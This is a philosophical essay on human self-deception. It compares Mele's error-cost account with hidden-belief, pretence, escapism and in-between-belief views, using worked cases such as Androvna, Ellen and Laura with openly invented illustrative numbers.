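Wishes bias belief only sometimes, and Mele explains when they do so in terms of how much a person would mind being mistaken. He draws on a theory of everyday hypothesis testing by the psychologists Friedrich, Trope and Liberman. According to this theory, people mainly try to avoid the errors they would mind most. The more they would mind falsely believing something, the more confident they need to be before they stop testing it and believe it.

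Some made-up numbers illustrate how this might work for Androvna. Suppose that falsely believing "I am well" would cost her 2. The cost is low because her cancer would be incurable, so the mistake would lose her little except time to prepare. Falsely believing "I am ill" would cost her 8, because she would give up her work and live in terror for nothing. Let q be the probability that she is well. Then:

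- the expected cost of believing "I am well" is 2 × (1 − q);
- the expected cost of believing "I am ill" is 8 × q.

The two expected losses are equal when q, the probability that she is well, is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2, so she accepts that she is well whenever q is at least 0.2. If q is 0.3, the expected loss is 1.4 for believing she is well and 2.4 for believing she is ill, so she accepts that she is well although she is probably ill.

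Now suppose that someone discovers a treatment that works if patients start it early. Androvna could now die if she falsely believes that she is well, so the harm of that error rises from 2 to 12. The threshold becomes 12 / (12 + 8) = 0.6. At a probability of 0.3 she no longer accepts that she is well, even though her symptoms are the same and she wants to be healthy as much as before.

The psychologists' full theory has separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting a hypothesis, with room for further testing between them, and it takes account of the effort of gathering information. It does not require Androvna to calculate anything. Mele thinks a stronger aversion to one mistake can make people look harder for evidence on one side, without their having any view about which way of looking would protect them from error.

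Mele bases his answer to Bermúdez's selectivity problem on this theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and does not want it to come from exploited farmers. If he is an ordinary customer, it takes a lot of evidence to convince him that it does. If he works for a fair-trade organisation and would lose credibility by eating such chocolate, he becomes more alert to the evidence, though his desire is just as strong. The theory also covers twisted self-deception. A jealous husband may be much more afraid of wrongly trusting his wife than of wrongly suspecting her. If the first mistake would be four times as bad for him as the second, he will believe in an affair once its probability reaches 0.2. Bermúdez replies that people often do not deceive themselves even when a mistake would do them little harm. Mele and Eric Funkhouser answer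 that too many things affect belief for any theory to predict every case.

A more serious difficulty is that we can often choose which mistake to count as worse to suit the result. The heavy caffeine users in Kunda's study had the most to lose by wrongly dismissing the warning, and they could have protected themselves by drinking less coffee. If they had been more convinced than everyone else, the theory could have explained that equally well. To test it, researchers would need to measure separately how much each mistake matters to people, before finding out what they believe.

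The theory also counts only the costs of error, but Androvna surely fears more than a false diagnosis. A true belief that she has cancer would be at least as painful. Suppose that believing she is ill has a cost of 8 in distress, whether or not it is true. With no treatment available, believing she is well can never have a cost above 2, so no evidence could persuade her that she is ill. With the treatment, she would believe she is well only if the probability of being well were above one third, so at 0.3 she would just about accept the bad news. This version better explains why a doctor would ignore unmistakable symptoms. But it implies that she is driven largely by a wish not to believe she has cancer, rather than by a concern to avoid mistakes.

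### The will and the letters

Mele explains Androvna's conduct by proposing that she believes she is well and also believes there is a significant chance she is not. People often prepare for things they do not believe will happen. For example, most people who buy home insurance do not believe their houses will burn down.

This works well for the will. Suppose that drawing one up would burden Androvna with 1 unit of time and trouble, and would spare her family 20 units if she died. The will is then worth writing whenever the probability of her dying soon is above 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. At a probability of 30 per cent, it would spare them 6 units on average, in return for 1 unit of trouble. She could be 70 per cent confident that she is well, or even 90 per cent, and still have a good reason to write it. Such conduct shows how people weigh a possibility against what is at stake, so we cannot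 work out what they believe from it unless we know the stakes.

In *Self-deception as affective coping*, Lauria, Preissmann and Clément (2016) consider a similar explanation for a father who believes that his son is good at mathematics and yet hires a tutor for him. The father might have a confidence of 0.7 that his son is doing well and 0.3 that he is not. This would explain why he hires the tutor and feels anxious, and since the two numbers add up to 1, his state of mind involves no contradiction. Lauria and colleagues add that many self-deceivers take no precautions and show no anxiety, and may have no suspicion at all.

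A suspicion could explain Androvna's avoidance, as it explains why Burke stays away from the doctor. If the cancer is incurable, a scan could not save her life but might destroy her hope. Her friends' questions could do the same, so she has a motive for changing the subject even if she thinks she is probably well.

The letters are harder to explain in this way. Urging relatives to visit soon makes sense as a precaution, since it takes little effort and she would regret not seeing them if she turned out to be dying. Saying farewell now makes less sense as a precaution, because if she is well, she has alarmed people for no reason. A soldier who expects to survive may write a farewell letter, but he will usually leave it with someone to post only if he dies, whereas Androvna sends hers now. So the letters support the claim that she expects to die better than the will does. They are not conclusive,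 because a 30 per cent chance of dying is frightening, and frightened people may become unusually affectionate. She also only hints at farewell, when someone who had accepted that she was dying could have told her family so.

### Porcher's objection

Porcher argues that Mele cannot explain conduct like Androvna's without giving up what makes his account attractive. The argument begins with an author who wants a journal to accept a paper. This desire alone would not lead the author to avoid evidence that the journal will reject it. The author must also have some sense that it will or might do so, or there would be nothing to avoid. Mele replies that a desire can trigger biases in people who have no idea that their evidence favours not-p. That may be true of someone who merely misreads a symptom. It is less convincing for avoidance, even in Beth's case, since a photograph of her brothers would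 not hurt if she did not register what it suggested. But she could register the threat without believing that she was not the favourite, and Porcher requires only that the unwelcome information be somewhere in her mind.

Mele supplies this information when he says that Androvna suspects she has cancer, or believes that there is a significant chance of it. Porcher then asks what sort of state this is, and finds a problem with each answer:

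- It might be a second belief, alongside her belief that she is well. Then she believes p and also, less confidently, believes not-p. The static puzzle returns, and Mele would need something like Davidson's boundary to keep the two beliefs apart.
- It might be a suspicion, understood as a special attitude that is not a belief. Then Mele has added an extra kind of mental state to explain the conflict, just as his opponents do. He would have to say what it is, and how it can sometimes override a belief in guiding what she does.
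- There might be only one belief, that she is well, which she holds with less than full confidence. Porcher thinks this is the most charitable reading. Her confidence would rise and fall between 0.5 and 1 as friends, memories and symptoms affected it. But when she writes her will and her letters, Porcher argues, she seems more confident that she has cancer than that she does not. Her confidence in p must then sometimes fall below 0.5, and at those times she does not believe p.

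Porcher argues that if her confidence can range from 0 to 1, Mele can no longer simply say that she believes she is well. He would have to say that she believes it when she acts as if she were well and disbelieves it when she acts as if she were ill, which would neither explain nor predict anything. Porcher concludes that we cannot accurately describe her as believing either that she is well or that she is not.

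The argument against two beliefs is the weakest part of this account. "There is a significant chance that I have cancer" is not a less confident version of "I have cancer", and it does not contradict "I do not have cancer". A traveller can believe that her train will be on time while recognising a fair chance that it will be late. Mele can therefore accept that Androvna has two beliefs without bringing back the static puzzle.

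Paul Noordhof raises a different doubt. He suggests that Androvna's conscious belief that she is well might not last long alongside a conscious belief that she may well have cancer. This is plausible. If the traveller thought about both of her beliefs together, she would probably end up saying only that the train is likely to be on time. And if Androvna thought that a patient had a 30 per cent chance of late-stage cancer, she would not say that the patient was well. She may be able to keep both beliefs by rarely considering them together, and refusing to discuss her health with friends would help. But this makes her look a little more like Carlos than Mele would like.

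Porcher is too quick to infer from Androvna's conduct that she has a single belief with varying confidence. She would have reason to write a will at any chance of death above 5 per cent, so the will does not show that her confidence in p has fallen below 0.5. The objection therefore has to rest on the letters, which support it but do not establish it.

Two of Mele's commitments are also in tension, which Porcher does not mention. Mele says that readers who think in degrees should take "believes that p" to mean a confidence above 0.5. Yet on the error-cost model, Androvna can accept that she is well when her confidence is only 0.3. Perhaps her confidence rises once she stops looking for evidence. Otherwise Mele must either allow that people can believe what they think is more likely false than true, or say that accepting p in this sense is not yet believing it.

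### Confidence that shifts

One can also answer Porcher by accepting that Androvna's confidence sometimes falls below 0.5 and explaining why. Chan and Rowbottom (2019), in *Self-deception and shifting degrees of belief*, argue that self-deceivers can have very unstable degrees of belief, and that this explains their inconsistent behaviour better than Mele's account does. In their example, a husband is confident that his wife is faithful until he comes across evidence that threatens this belief. His confidence collapses, which makes him realise how much he wants her to be faithful, and he despairs. The despair turns his attention to signs of her love, and he ends up more confident than his evidence warrants. At every stage he has some confidence that she is faithful and some that she is not, but he never fully believes both.

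Androvna could go through a similar cycle. At work, surrounded by patients who are much sicker than she is, she might be 80 per cent confident that she is well. When she is alone at night and in pain, she might be only 30 per cent confident, and she writes to a cousin. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the same idea for people who are not deceiving themselves. On this view, someone can sincerely say that death is not bad and then tremble when it is near, because the change of situation has lowered their confidence.

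Porcher's complaint that a fluctuating belief would explain nothing holds if our only evidence that Androvna's confidence had fallen is the letter we want to explain, but not if we can say what makes it fall. We can then predict when she will write. We would expect her letters to follow bad nights and worrying symptoms, and her avoidance of the subject to be strongest when something has just reminded her of it. If she wrote the letters calmly between appointments, while telling her secretary that she had never felt better, shifting confidence would not be a good explanation.

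The will fits this account less well than the letters do. A detailed will takes weeks of appointments and paperwork, and she would have to continue with it on her confident days. A constant suspicion explains the will better than an occasional collapse of confidence. Both explanations could be true. Her confidence could stay around 0.7 most of the time, low enough to justify a will, and drop sharply on the nights she writes letters.

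Pedrini, in *Liberalizing Self-Deception*, goes further and argues that philosophers should stop looking for one state that is typical of self-deceivers. Self-deception, on this view, is a process in which people may pass through several states. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen attribute a similar view to Pedrini's more recent work (2024), in which self-deceivers vacillate between attitudes. This view is more realistic for an illness that lasts for months, during which Androvna might believe, hope and suspect different things. It is also harder to test, because almost any behaviour will fit some stage of the process unless the theory specifies what moves people from one stage to the next.

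If confidence does shift, it is no longer clear that self-deception should require confidence above 0.5. In *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception*, Lynch (2012) suggests that deflationary accounts would better explain at least one kind of inner tension if they referred to unwarranted degrees of conviction instead of unwarranted beliefs. Androvna's symptoms are so plain that she should have almost no confidence that she is well. On Lynch's proposal, she could be deceiving herself at 0.7 and also at 0.3, since both are far too high. This removes the threshold problem but makes her avowal harder to interpret. If her confidence is usually about 0.3, she thinks she probably has cancer, and we need another explanation of how she can sincerely say that she is well.

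## Avowal without belief: the student who avoids her marks

Several philosophers hold that self-deceived people can sincerely avow something without believing it. They would say this of Ellen, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ellen says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her results. She says she doesn't need to, since she knows she got everything right. Her grades are poor, and when her teacher tries to discuss them with her at the end of a lesson, she hurries away. She also ignores an email from the teacher with the subject line "your class performance". She seems calm and confident, but she dreads seeing the results, talking to the teacher or reading the email.

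Here p is "I am doing well in biology" and not-p is "I am doing badly". Unlike Androvna, who drew up a will, Ellen does not prepare for the worst. The only evidence that she believes not-p is what she avoids and how she feels about it.

Nicole, the main example in Eric Funkhouser's *Do the Self-Deceived Get What They Want?* (2005), avoids the truth in a similar way. In Pedrini's retelling in *What Does the Self-Deceiver Want?* (2012), Nicole's friends have seen her husband Tony's car outside her best friend Rachel's house when he had told Nicole he was going out with his own friends. He has also lost much of his sexual interest in Nicole. She insists that he is faithful and explains away the evidence. Yet when Tony says he is out with his friends, she avoids Rachel's house, even if she has to change her route.

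*Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, by Porcher, quotes Robert Audi's 1982 example of Ann, who is dying of cancer. Nobody has told her so, and she has avoided letting her doctor give her a prognosis. But she knows more medicine than most people and is aware of her long, steady decline. She talks with apparent sincerity about recovering and about her plans for the distant future, though her talk lacks full conviction or has too much of it, and depression or anxiety often follows. The anxiety is better evidence of self-deception than her tone of voice, because if too little conviction and too much both count as signs, Ann could hardly talk about recovery without seeming self-deceived.

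Philosophers call these deep-conflict cases, meaning cases in which conduct seems to show a belief in not-p while the person sincerely avows p.

### From avoidance to a hidden belief

Funkhouser's argument starts from how precisely Nicole avoids the evidence. She stays away from one house at exactly the times when she might find Tony there. To do this, she must have some idea of what she would see. Funkhouser concludes that self-deceivers like her know, or at least believe, that p is false.

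Her avowal supports the opposite conclusion, but Funkhouser gives more weight to what people do than to what they say. Lynch explains why this is usually right. We learn how firmly people believe something by seeing what they will risk on it. If I say that some food isn't poisoned, you learn less about what I believe than if you see me eat it. In another example, which Lynch takes from Tamar Gendler, a man diagnosed with a terminal illness explains the diagnosis away whenever anyone asks, but he accepts a drug that would cure the illness and would harm anyone who did not have it. If he was ill, he could deny it without harm, but he would die if he refused the drug. Gendler and Lynch infer that he thought he was ill all along.

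This inference is too quick. Suppose the drug's harm to a healthy person is a tenth as bad as dying. Then the drug is worth taking whenever the probability of illness is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The man could be fairly confident that he was well and still take it, just as Androvna could be fairly confident and still write a will.

Lynch's test is also hard to apply to Ellen, because her avoidance is itself risky. If she is failing, her teacher might be able to help, and the longer she waits, the less time she has to catch up. By keeping away, she gives up help that she would not need if p were true, so in this respect she acts as if she were doing well. But her dread and her hurry to leave suggest that she is not simply confident.

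If Funkhouser is right that Ellen believes not-p, we still need to explain her avowal, because she is not lying. Funkhouser attributes it to a false second-order belief, a belief about what one believes. Ellen correctly believes that she is doing badly in biology, but she also believes that she believes she is doing well. These beliefs do not contradict each other, because one is about her marks and the other is about her own mind. The static puzzle therefore does not arise, and we do not need to divide her mind as Davidson divided Carlos's.

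Kent Bach's distinction between believing and thinking, drawn in a comment on Mele, makes it easier to understand how anyone could be so wrong about her own beliefs. Normally, if you believe something, you think it as soon as the subject comes up. Self-deceivers resist this tendency by rationalising, turning their attention elsewhere, or filling their minds with more agreeable thoughts. In Bach's example, a betrayed husband keeps asking his wife where she has been without ever explicitly thinking that she is unfaithful. If someone mentions biology, Ellen might think of a question she once answered well in class. If such thoughts are all that come to mind, she could easily mistake them for her considered opinion. Bach does not think that self-deception requires a hidden belief, but his distinction helps those who do.

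### What the avowal might be

Audi agrees that Ellen does not believe she is doing well, but does not explain her avowal by a second-order belief. On Audi's account, self-deceivers have unconscious knowledge or an unconscious true belief that not-p, and they sincerely avow p or are disposed to. Audi regards sincere avowal as a main element of believing, almost a "virtual belief", but not as sufficient for belief on its own.

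Gendler thinks self-deception is a kind of pretence. On this view, Ellen is imagining that she is doing well, which can feel like believing it and can guide some of her actions. Her imagining differs from belief because she is not trying to imagine what is true.

Jordi Fernández's account is close to Funkhouser's. For Fernández, Ellen has a false second-order belief about what she believes, which explains why she sincerely says she is doing well. Funkhouser's 2005 paper treats all self-deception as a failure of self-knowledge like Ellen's, while Fernández treats deep-conflict cases as only one type.

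None of these philosophers discusses Ellen, but their accounts suggest different things about her:

| Account | What she would say | What she would feel | What she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi: sincere avowal without belief | That she is doing well, perhaps too faintly or too insistently | Anxiety or low spirits after talking about it | Act on the truth, since the avowal affects little apart from her speech |
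| Gendler: pretence | That she is doing well, perhaps with a story to go with it | Calm while she is absorbed in the pretence, and dread when something interrupts it | Act as if she were doing well while little is at stake, and on the truth when much is |
| Funkhouser and Fernández: false second-order belief | That she is doing well and that she really believes it | Dread that she cannot explain, or blames on something else | Act on the truth about her marks, while misdescribing her reasons |

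Ellen's words fit the second-order accounts slightly better than the other accounts. She claims to know that she didn't miss anything, which is a claim about her own mind as well as her tests. But people often say "I know" just for emphasis, so this is weak evidence.

All these accounts have trouble explaining behaviour that fits the avowal. Van Leeuwen describes a woman who says her failing business is about to recover, and takes out a loan because she expects profits. If she merely avows that it will recover, it is hard to see why she would borrow. A false second-order belief does not explain the loan much better, since someone who believes her business is failing should still be reluctant to borrow. Gendler's account does somewhat better, because pretence can guide action, but a loan is the sort of serious risk that should end the pretence. If Ellen signed up for an advanced biology course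 that required doing well in this one, we would have a similar reason to think she believed p at least to some degree.

### Whether self-deceivers must be wrong about themselves

Holton objects to Mele that people who openly protect a cherished belief are wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived. This objection seems to support Funkhouser and Fernández. Suppose Ellen said, "I think I'm doing fine, and I'm not opening that email because it might upset me." Her belief might be false and biased, but she would understand what she was doing. Holton concludes that self-deception also requires a mistake about oneself.

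The real Ellen does make such a mistake. She says she has no need to look, when she dreads looking. But this is a mistake about why she avoids her results. She could still be right that she believes she is doing well, and wrong about how she has protected that belief. Mele's sixth condition, that self-deceivers misjudge their own reasoning, allows for this kind of mistake. Holton's argument therefore gives us a reason to require some failure of self-knowledge, but does not favour Funkhouser's version over Mele's.

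### Deceived, deluded or escaping

Mele's account covers people who have no hidden knowledge. Beth, who dwelt on the photographs that showed her father doting on her, may have been wholly convinced that she was his favourite. In 2005 Funkhouser classed people like her as self-deluded rather than self-deceived. Audi and Gendler have also argued that accounts like Mele's describe self-delusion.

Audi uses the story of a plane crash to argue that Mele's original conditions are too weak. In the story, Audi wants to believe that mechanical failure caused the crash, and looks for people who think so. But one person Audi finds, Eva, turns out to believe that it was a bomb, and her good argument convinces Audi. The cause was mechanical failure, and the evidence, though complicated, favours that explanation overall. Audi's biased search has led to a false belief, but Audi has simply made an error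 and feels no inner conflict about it.

This is not a good counterexample to Mele, because Audi's wish favoured mechanical failure and the false belief is that there was a bomb. The wish led Audi to Eva but didn't make the bomb theory more attractive. The false belief therefore looks accidental, and we can learn little from it about Beth, whose wish favoured the belief she ended up with.

Audi also thinks that whether people are self-deceived depends on their present state, not on how they got into it. If someone created a perfect replica of Ellen this minute, the replica would be self-deceived too. But it would not meet Mele's conditions, because it would never have treated any evidence in a biased way. So Audi and Mele disagree about whether a person's history matters, as well as about whether to include inner conflict.

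Lynch answers the charge of delusion by arguing that people who deceive themselves in Mele's way are rarely free of doubt. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the women who drank a lot of caffeine rated how convinced they were at about 3 out of 6, while everyone else averaged about 3.5, so these women had not simply dismissed the warning. Lynch takes such results to suggest that self-deceivers seldom convince themselves fully, since normal people cannot completely ignore good evidence. Their doubts concern something that matters to them, so they bother them more than doubts about a football score would. These doubts explain much of the tension without a hidden belief, though group averages do not show how torn any one woman felt.

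Lynch then argues that the people in deep-conflict cases are the ones who are not self-deceived. Someone who knows an unpleasant truth and avoids thinking about it is engaged in escapism. Lynch takes this idea from J. L. Longeway, who lists ways of escaping what one knows, such as denying it aloud, keeping busy with other things, and avoiding reminders of it, including places and people. If Ellen knows she is doing badly, this describes her well. Lynch points out that "Jones is deceiving himself" would be badly ambiguous if it could mean either that Jones doesn't believe something or that he knows it and won't face it. Escapism also has little in common with deceiving other people, because it leaves nobody with a false or unwarranted belief about the matter.

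This last point works better against Audi and Gendler than against Funkhouser. If Ellen merely avows or imagines that she is doing well, it is unclear what she has been deceived about. On Funkhouser's account, she has a false belief about her own mind. But a friend who said that Ellen was deceiving herself would probably mean that she was wrong about her marks, not about her beliefs.

Ordinary usage may not settle which cases count as self-deception. In a survey that Lynch cites, Mele found that people were inclined to call it self-deception when someone had a false or unwarranted belief of the kind he describes. Lynch says we would also want to know how they would classify deep-conflict cases. Funkhouser later gave up the distinction between self-deception and self-delusion as ad hoc, and now counts both sorts of case as self-deception. That seems sensible, since we could not learn what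 Ellen believes from a label. Lynch and Funkhouser (in 2005) agree that people in deep-conflict cases, as philosophers usually describe them, know the truth. Mele questions whether we need to suppose this.

### How much avoidance shows

Mele replies that suspicion is enough to explain avoidance. Ellen can see from the subject line that an email might contain bad news, and leave it unopened, without believing that it does. Nicole, too, needs only to suspect an affair to know which house to avoid and when. Pedrini also doubts that we need to credit self-deceivers with knowing the truth "deep down". Nicole's efforts to explain the evidence away fit Mele's reply, because they make more sense if she has not yet made up her mind.

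We can use made-up numbers to show how much we can learn from Ellen's avoidance. Suppose that, before we see her avoid anything, we assign a probability of 0.2 to her believing she is failing, 0.3 to her only suspecting it, and 0.5 to her being confident of doing well. Suppose also that she would avoid her results with a probability of 0.8 if she believed she was failing, 0.6 if she only suspected it, and 0.1 if she was confident. To update each probability, we multiply it by the corresponding chance of avoidance, then divide by the sum of the three products, 0.39.

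| Ellen's state | Probability before | Chance of avoidance | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes she is failing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Suspects she is failing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Is confident of doing well | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The student's avoidance is strong evidence against confidence, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.13. But it hardly helps us tell belief from suspicion. Suspicion was somewhat more probable than belief before, and it still is.

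Funkhouser could reply that suspicion leads to avoidance much less often, say with a chance of 0.2 instead of 0.6. The probability that Ellen believes she is failing would then rise to about 0.59. But we could just as well argue that Ellen might be more likely to avoid her results if she only suspects she is failing than if she is sure of it. She would still have some hope to lose, whereas someone who is sure has little to learn from the email.

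Ellen avoids her results, her teacher and the email, but these are probably not independent pieces of evidence that she believes she is failing. If they were, the probability that she believes it would rise to about 0.61. But if some students avoid bad news whenever they suspect it and others never do, then once we have seen Ellen ignore her results, we should expect her to avoid her teacher as well, and we would learn little more when she does.

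The initial probabilities matter too, and there is some evidence that real students can be confident despite poor marks. In *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss*, Roy-Chowdhury compared the mathematics grades that teenagers remembered with the grades on record. The teenagers misremembered lower grades more often, and their memories were more flattering when more time had passed. Changes in their academic self-confidence correlated with the grades they remembered, not the grades they had received. This suggests that many of them really believed they had done better than they had. But Audi could still say that they were only avowing flattering grades, and the study is not much evidence about students who run from their teachers.

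To separate belief from suspicion, we would need to see Ellen make a choice that makes sense only if she is probably failing. Suppose she could withdraw from the course, and that withdrawing would help her if she was failing and harm her equally if she was doing well. Then withdrawing would make sense only if she was more than 50 per cent confident that she was failing. If she understood this and withdrew, her withdrawal would be much better evidence that she believed she was failing than her avoidance is. Even then, she might have come to believe it only when she had to decide.

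Ellen's avoidance may be better evidence of what she wants. If she mainly wanted to pass, either believing or suspecting that she was failing would give her a reason to see her teacher while there was still time. By running away, she acts as though avoiding bad news matters more to her, at least at that moment. According to Funkhouser, she wants to believe that she is doing well but ends up with only the false belief that she believes it. But people also put off things they dread when they care more about the result than about their peace of mind, so we cannot conclude that passing matters less to her.

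The calculation also assumes that Ellen is in exactly one of three definite states. Funkhouser later doubted this about deep-conflict cases and argued that there may be no fact about which of the two claims such a person believes.

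## Neither believing nor disbelieving: the partner who denies an affair

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of a lover who says, and means it, that their partner is not having an affair, but who at times "acts as if they know" about one. He thinks it would be inaccurate to say either that this person believes the partner is faithful or that they believe the partner is cheating. In 2005 Funkhouser held that Nicole knew about Tony's affair, but by 2009 he had come to a view similar to Schwitzgebel's.

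Schwitzgebel doesn't name the lover, so we can call her Laura and her partner Paul. Here p is "Paul is faithful" and not-p is "Paul is having an affair". Laura's conduct is more mixed than Nicole's, since some of what she does and feels fits her avowal and some of it doesn't.

### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) starts from dispositions, which are tendencies to do something under certain conditions. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water. Some words for people describe clusters of dispositions. Hot-tempered people respond angrily to small provocations, cool off slowly after a fight, and get frustrated quickly when they can't have their way. To be hot-tempered is just to have enough of these tendencies, and Schwitzgebel thinks believing something is similar.

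Take the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People who believe this tend to have dispositions of three kinds:

- Behavioural: they say that there is beer, go to the fridge when they want one, and offer one to a thirsty guest.
- Cognitive: they draw conclusions from it, such as that there is beer in the house.
- Felt, or "phenomenal": they are surprised if they open the fridge and find none.

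Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that we associate with a belief its stereotype. On his dispositional account, to believe p is to match the stereotype for believing p closely enough in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even feeling sure of p whenever you think about it isn't enough, which Schwitzgebel illustrates with self-deception, among other examples.

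People can also fail to show a disposition without this counting against their belief. Joe is stingy and doesn't offer his guest a beer, but nobody would conclude that he thinks the fridge is empty. His stinginess excuses the failure to offer. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule will separate good excuses from bad ones, but it helps to ask how far the odd behaviour spreads. Joe's doesn't spread far, because he acts as though there is beer in the fridge once the guest has gone.

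Someone who has all the dispositions in the stereotype for a belief has that belief, someone who has none of them lacks it, and many people fall somewhere between. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) applies the term "in-between state of belief" to anyone we can't quite accurately describe as either believing p or failing to believe it.

### What Laura does

The following responses are invented, but they are typical of the kind of person Schwitzgebel has in mind.

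| Situation | Laura's response | Which belief it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A friend asks whether Paul is having an affair | She says no at once, and feels sure of it | Paul is faithful |
| Paul leaves his phone unlocked on the table | She turns it face down and goes into another room | Paul is having an affair, or may be |
| Paul comes home two hours late | She feels sick, and doesn't believe his story about a meeting | Paul is having an affair |
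| They plan next summer's holiday | She pays the deposit and looks forward to going | Paul is faithful |

Laura partly fits two opposite stereotypes but fits neither well. Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper discusses a case like hers, and like that of the mother who stopped cleaning her son's room. Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she deplores a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When her husband worries about Adam, she defends him. But when Adam slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid, and when she accuses him, she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back.

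We might naturally say that Geraldine believes one thing at lunch and another at two in the morning, but this leaves open what she believes while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about Adam. Schwitzgebel raises this question and suggests that it has no answer, even for someone who knows everything about her. If we knew what Laura would say, do and feel in every possible situation, there would be nothing left to discover about what she believes "underneath it all".

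Schwitzgebel also denies that such people are merely unsure. Someone who is unsure how a coin will land is unsure all the time, whereas Laura is confident when her friend asks and just as confident of the opposite when Paul comes home late. He rejects the idea that any confidence above 0.5 amounts to belief. If a colour is 55 per cent yellow, 25 per cent blue and 20 per cent red, it would be artificial to call it yellow.

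### When a simple answer will do

We can still give a simple answer when we have a particular purpose. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel compares belief with the stability of a computer that crashes after print jobs but otherwise runs well. We can call it stable if a child wants to play games on it during a flight, but not if a friend wants to print a dissertation. If nobody has a particular use in mind, it is best to say when it crashes.

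Similarly, suppose Laura's friend wonders how Laura would react if someone mentioned the affair at dinner. "She thinks he's faithful" is a good enough answer, because it leads the friend to expect a denial. If Paul wonders whether she will accept another story about a late meeting, "she thinks you're cheating" is more useful. Laura's state of mind is the same in both conversations, but the best short description of it is different. This may explain some of the disagreement among philosophers, who will attribute the welcome belief to self-deceivers if they are most interested in what self-deceivers say, and the unwelcome one if they are most interested in what self-deceivers avoid.

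People might also say that Laura knows about the affair. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed but drives towards it the next morning anyway. According to Schwitzgebel, Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed but only partly believes it, because knowledge requires a capacity and belief requires a tendency. Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it. If Schwitzgebel is right, Laura might know about the affair without believing it is happening, which would make sense of the phrase "acts as if they know". However, Ben accepts that the bridge is closed as soon as something reminds him. Laura would explain away the evidence if someone reminded her of it, so it is less clear that she has the same capacity.

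### Describing the pattern

Schwitzgebel advises describing Laura in more detail instead of asking what she really believes. The description should cover where she fits each stereotype, where she departs from it, any pattern in the departures, and which of her dispositions matter for the purpose at hand. We might say that she is confident when considering general questions about Paul or their future, and frightened when she finds a particular piece of evidence. This is more informative than either "she believes it" or "she doesn't", because it suggests that she would calmly fill in a questionnaire about her relationship but be upset by a hotel receipt.

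Funkhouser reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Deception and the Limits of Folk Psychology* (2009). Porcher quotes its claim that our failure to say precisely what self-deceivers believe reflects "a real indeterminacy" rather than our limited point of view. Porcher locates the indeterminacy in our everyday concepts of belief and desire, which work well for people whose words, feelings and actions mostly agree but fail for people like Laura.

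Porcher therefore recommends describing self-deceivers' dispositions in as much detail as possible, comparing them with the stereotypes for various beliefs, and then investigating how the mixture arose. The term "in-between belief" only means that none of our usual labels fits Laura, not that she is in a special state. Porcher acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had yet developed a full account of self-deception along these lines.

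Such an account would need something more, because plenty of people are in between without deceiving themselves. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a student who says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine but correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. She just hasn't noticed the inconsistency. Laura, by contrast, has a motive for her confusion, and the motive affects how she treats the evidence. Mele's conditions already include both features. Perhaps Porcher could keep most of those conditions but, instead of requiring a false belief, require that the person match the stereotype for believing p much better than the evidence warrants.

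Porcher objects to Mele that a belief which comes and goes would explain and predict nothing. The same objection applies to saying only that Laura is between believing and disbelieving. The more detailed description allows predictions, but only because it specifies what triggers each response.

Tumulty's *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior* defends the view that some claims about what people believe are neither definitely true nor definitely false, partly because saying that someone has an attitude can help to shape it. If a friend told Laura, "You know perfectly well what he's doing," she might start to act more consistently like someone who knows, or she might defend Paul more fiercely. Neither response would show what she had believed before.

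### Whether shifting confidence is enough

In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) argues that we can describe people like Laura without a new category, as having a degree of belief in p that is highly sensitive to context. He also thinks that a mixed set of dispositions can conceal a definite belief. A man who skates warily and shudders at the thought of falling in, but doesn't warn the other skaters, may be a prankster who is sure that the ice is thin and would love to see somebody go through it.

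Schwitzgebel can answer that the prankster has an excuse, just as Joe does. But the example shows how much depends on finding the right excuses. If Laura had said no to her friend out of pride, she would be lying, and we could infer nothing about her belief from the first row of the table.

Rowbottom's proposal relies on the fact that confidence depends on background information. Suppose that Laura is 90 per cent confident that Paul is faithful, given an ordinary day, but only 30 per cent confident, given that he has just come home late with a thin excuse. When he comes home late, her confidence falls to 30 per cent because she has new information, although her view of how much a late return would show hasn't changed. This explains her fear that night, but not why she is so sure of him at lunch the next day. She still remembers the late return, so her confidence should still be about 30 per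 cent. Something other than information must have raised it. Rowbottom allows that degrees of belief may also change with mood, whether or not it is rational for them to do so.

Schwitzgebel has two objections to the shifting view, both concerning Juliet, a professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but consistently underestimates her black students. The first is that we can't use the view to determine what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. Rowbottom replies that her confidence may change only when something triggers a change, such as meeting a black student, and have a definite value the rest of the time. The reply seems right, and it applies equally to Geraldine at her desk.

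The second objection is harder to answer. Juliet can sincerely judge that the races are equal at the same moment as she has a racist reaction, for example while undermarking a black student's essay on equality. Likewise, Laura might go through Paul's jacket pockets while telling a friend on the phone that he would never cheat. A single degree of confidence can't be both high and low at once. Rowbottom suggests that it might be moving back and forth too fast to notice, or that Juliet might be wrong about how confident she is. Rowbottom admits that the first suggestion would be very difficult to test. The second is close to Funkhouser's earlier view that self-deceivers have false beliefs about their own beliefs.

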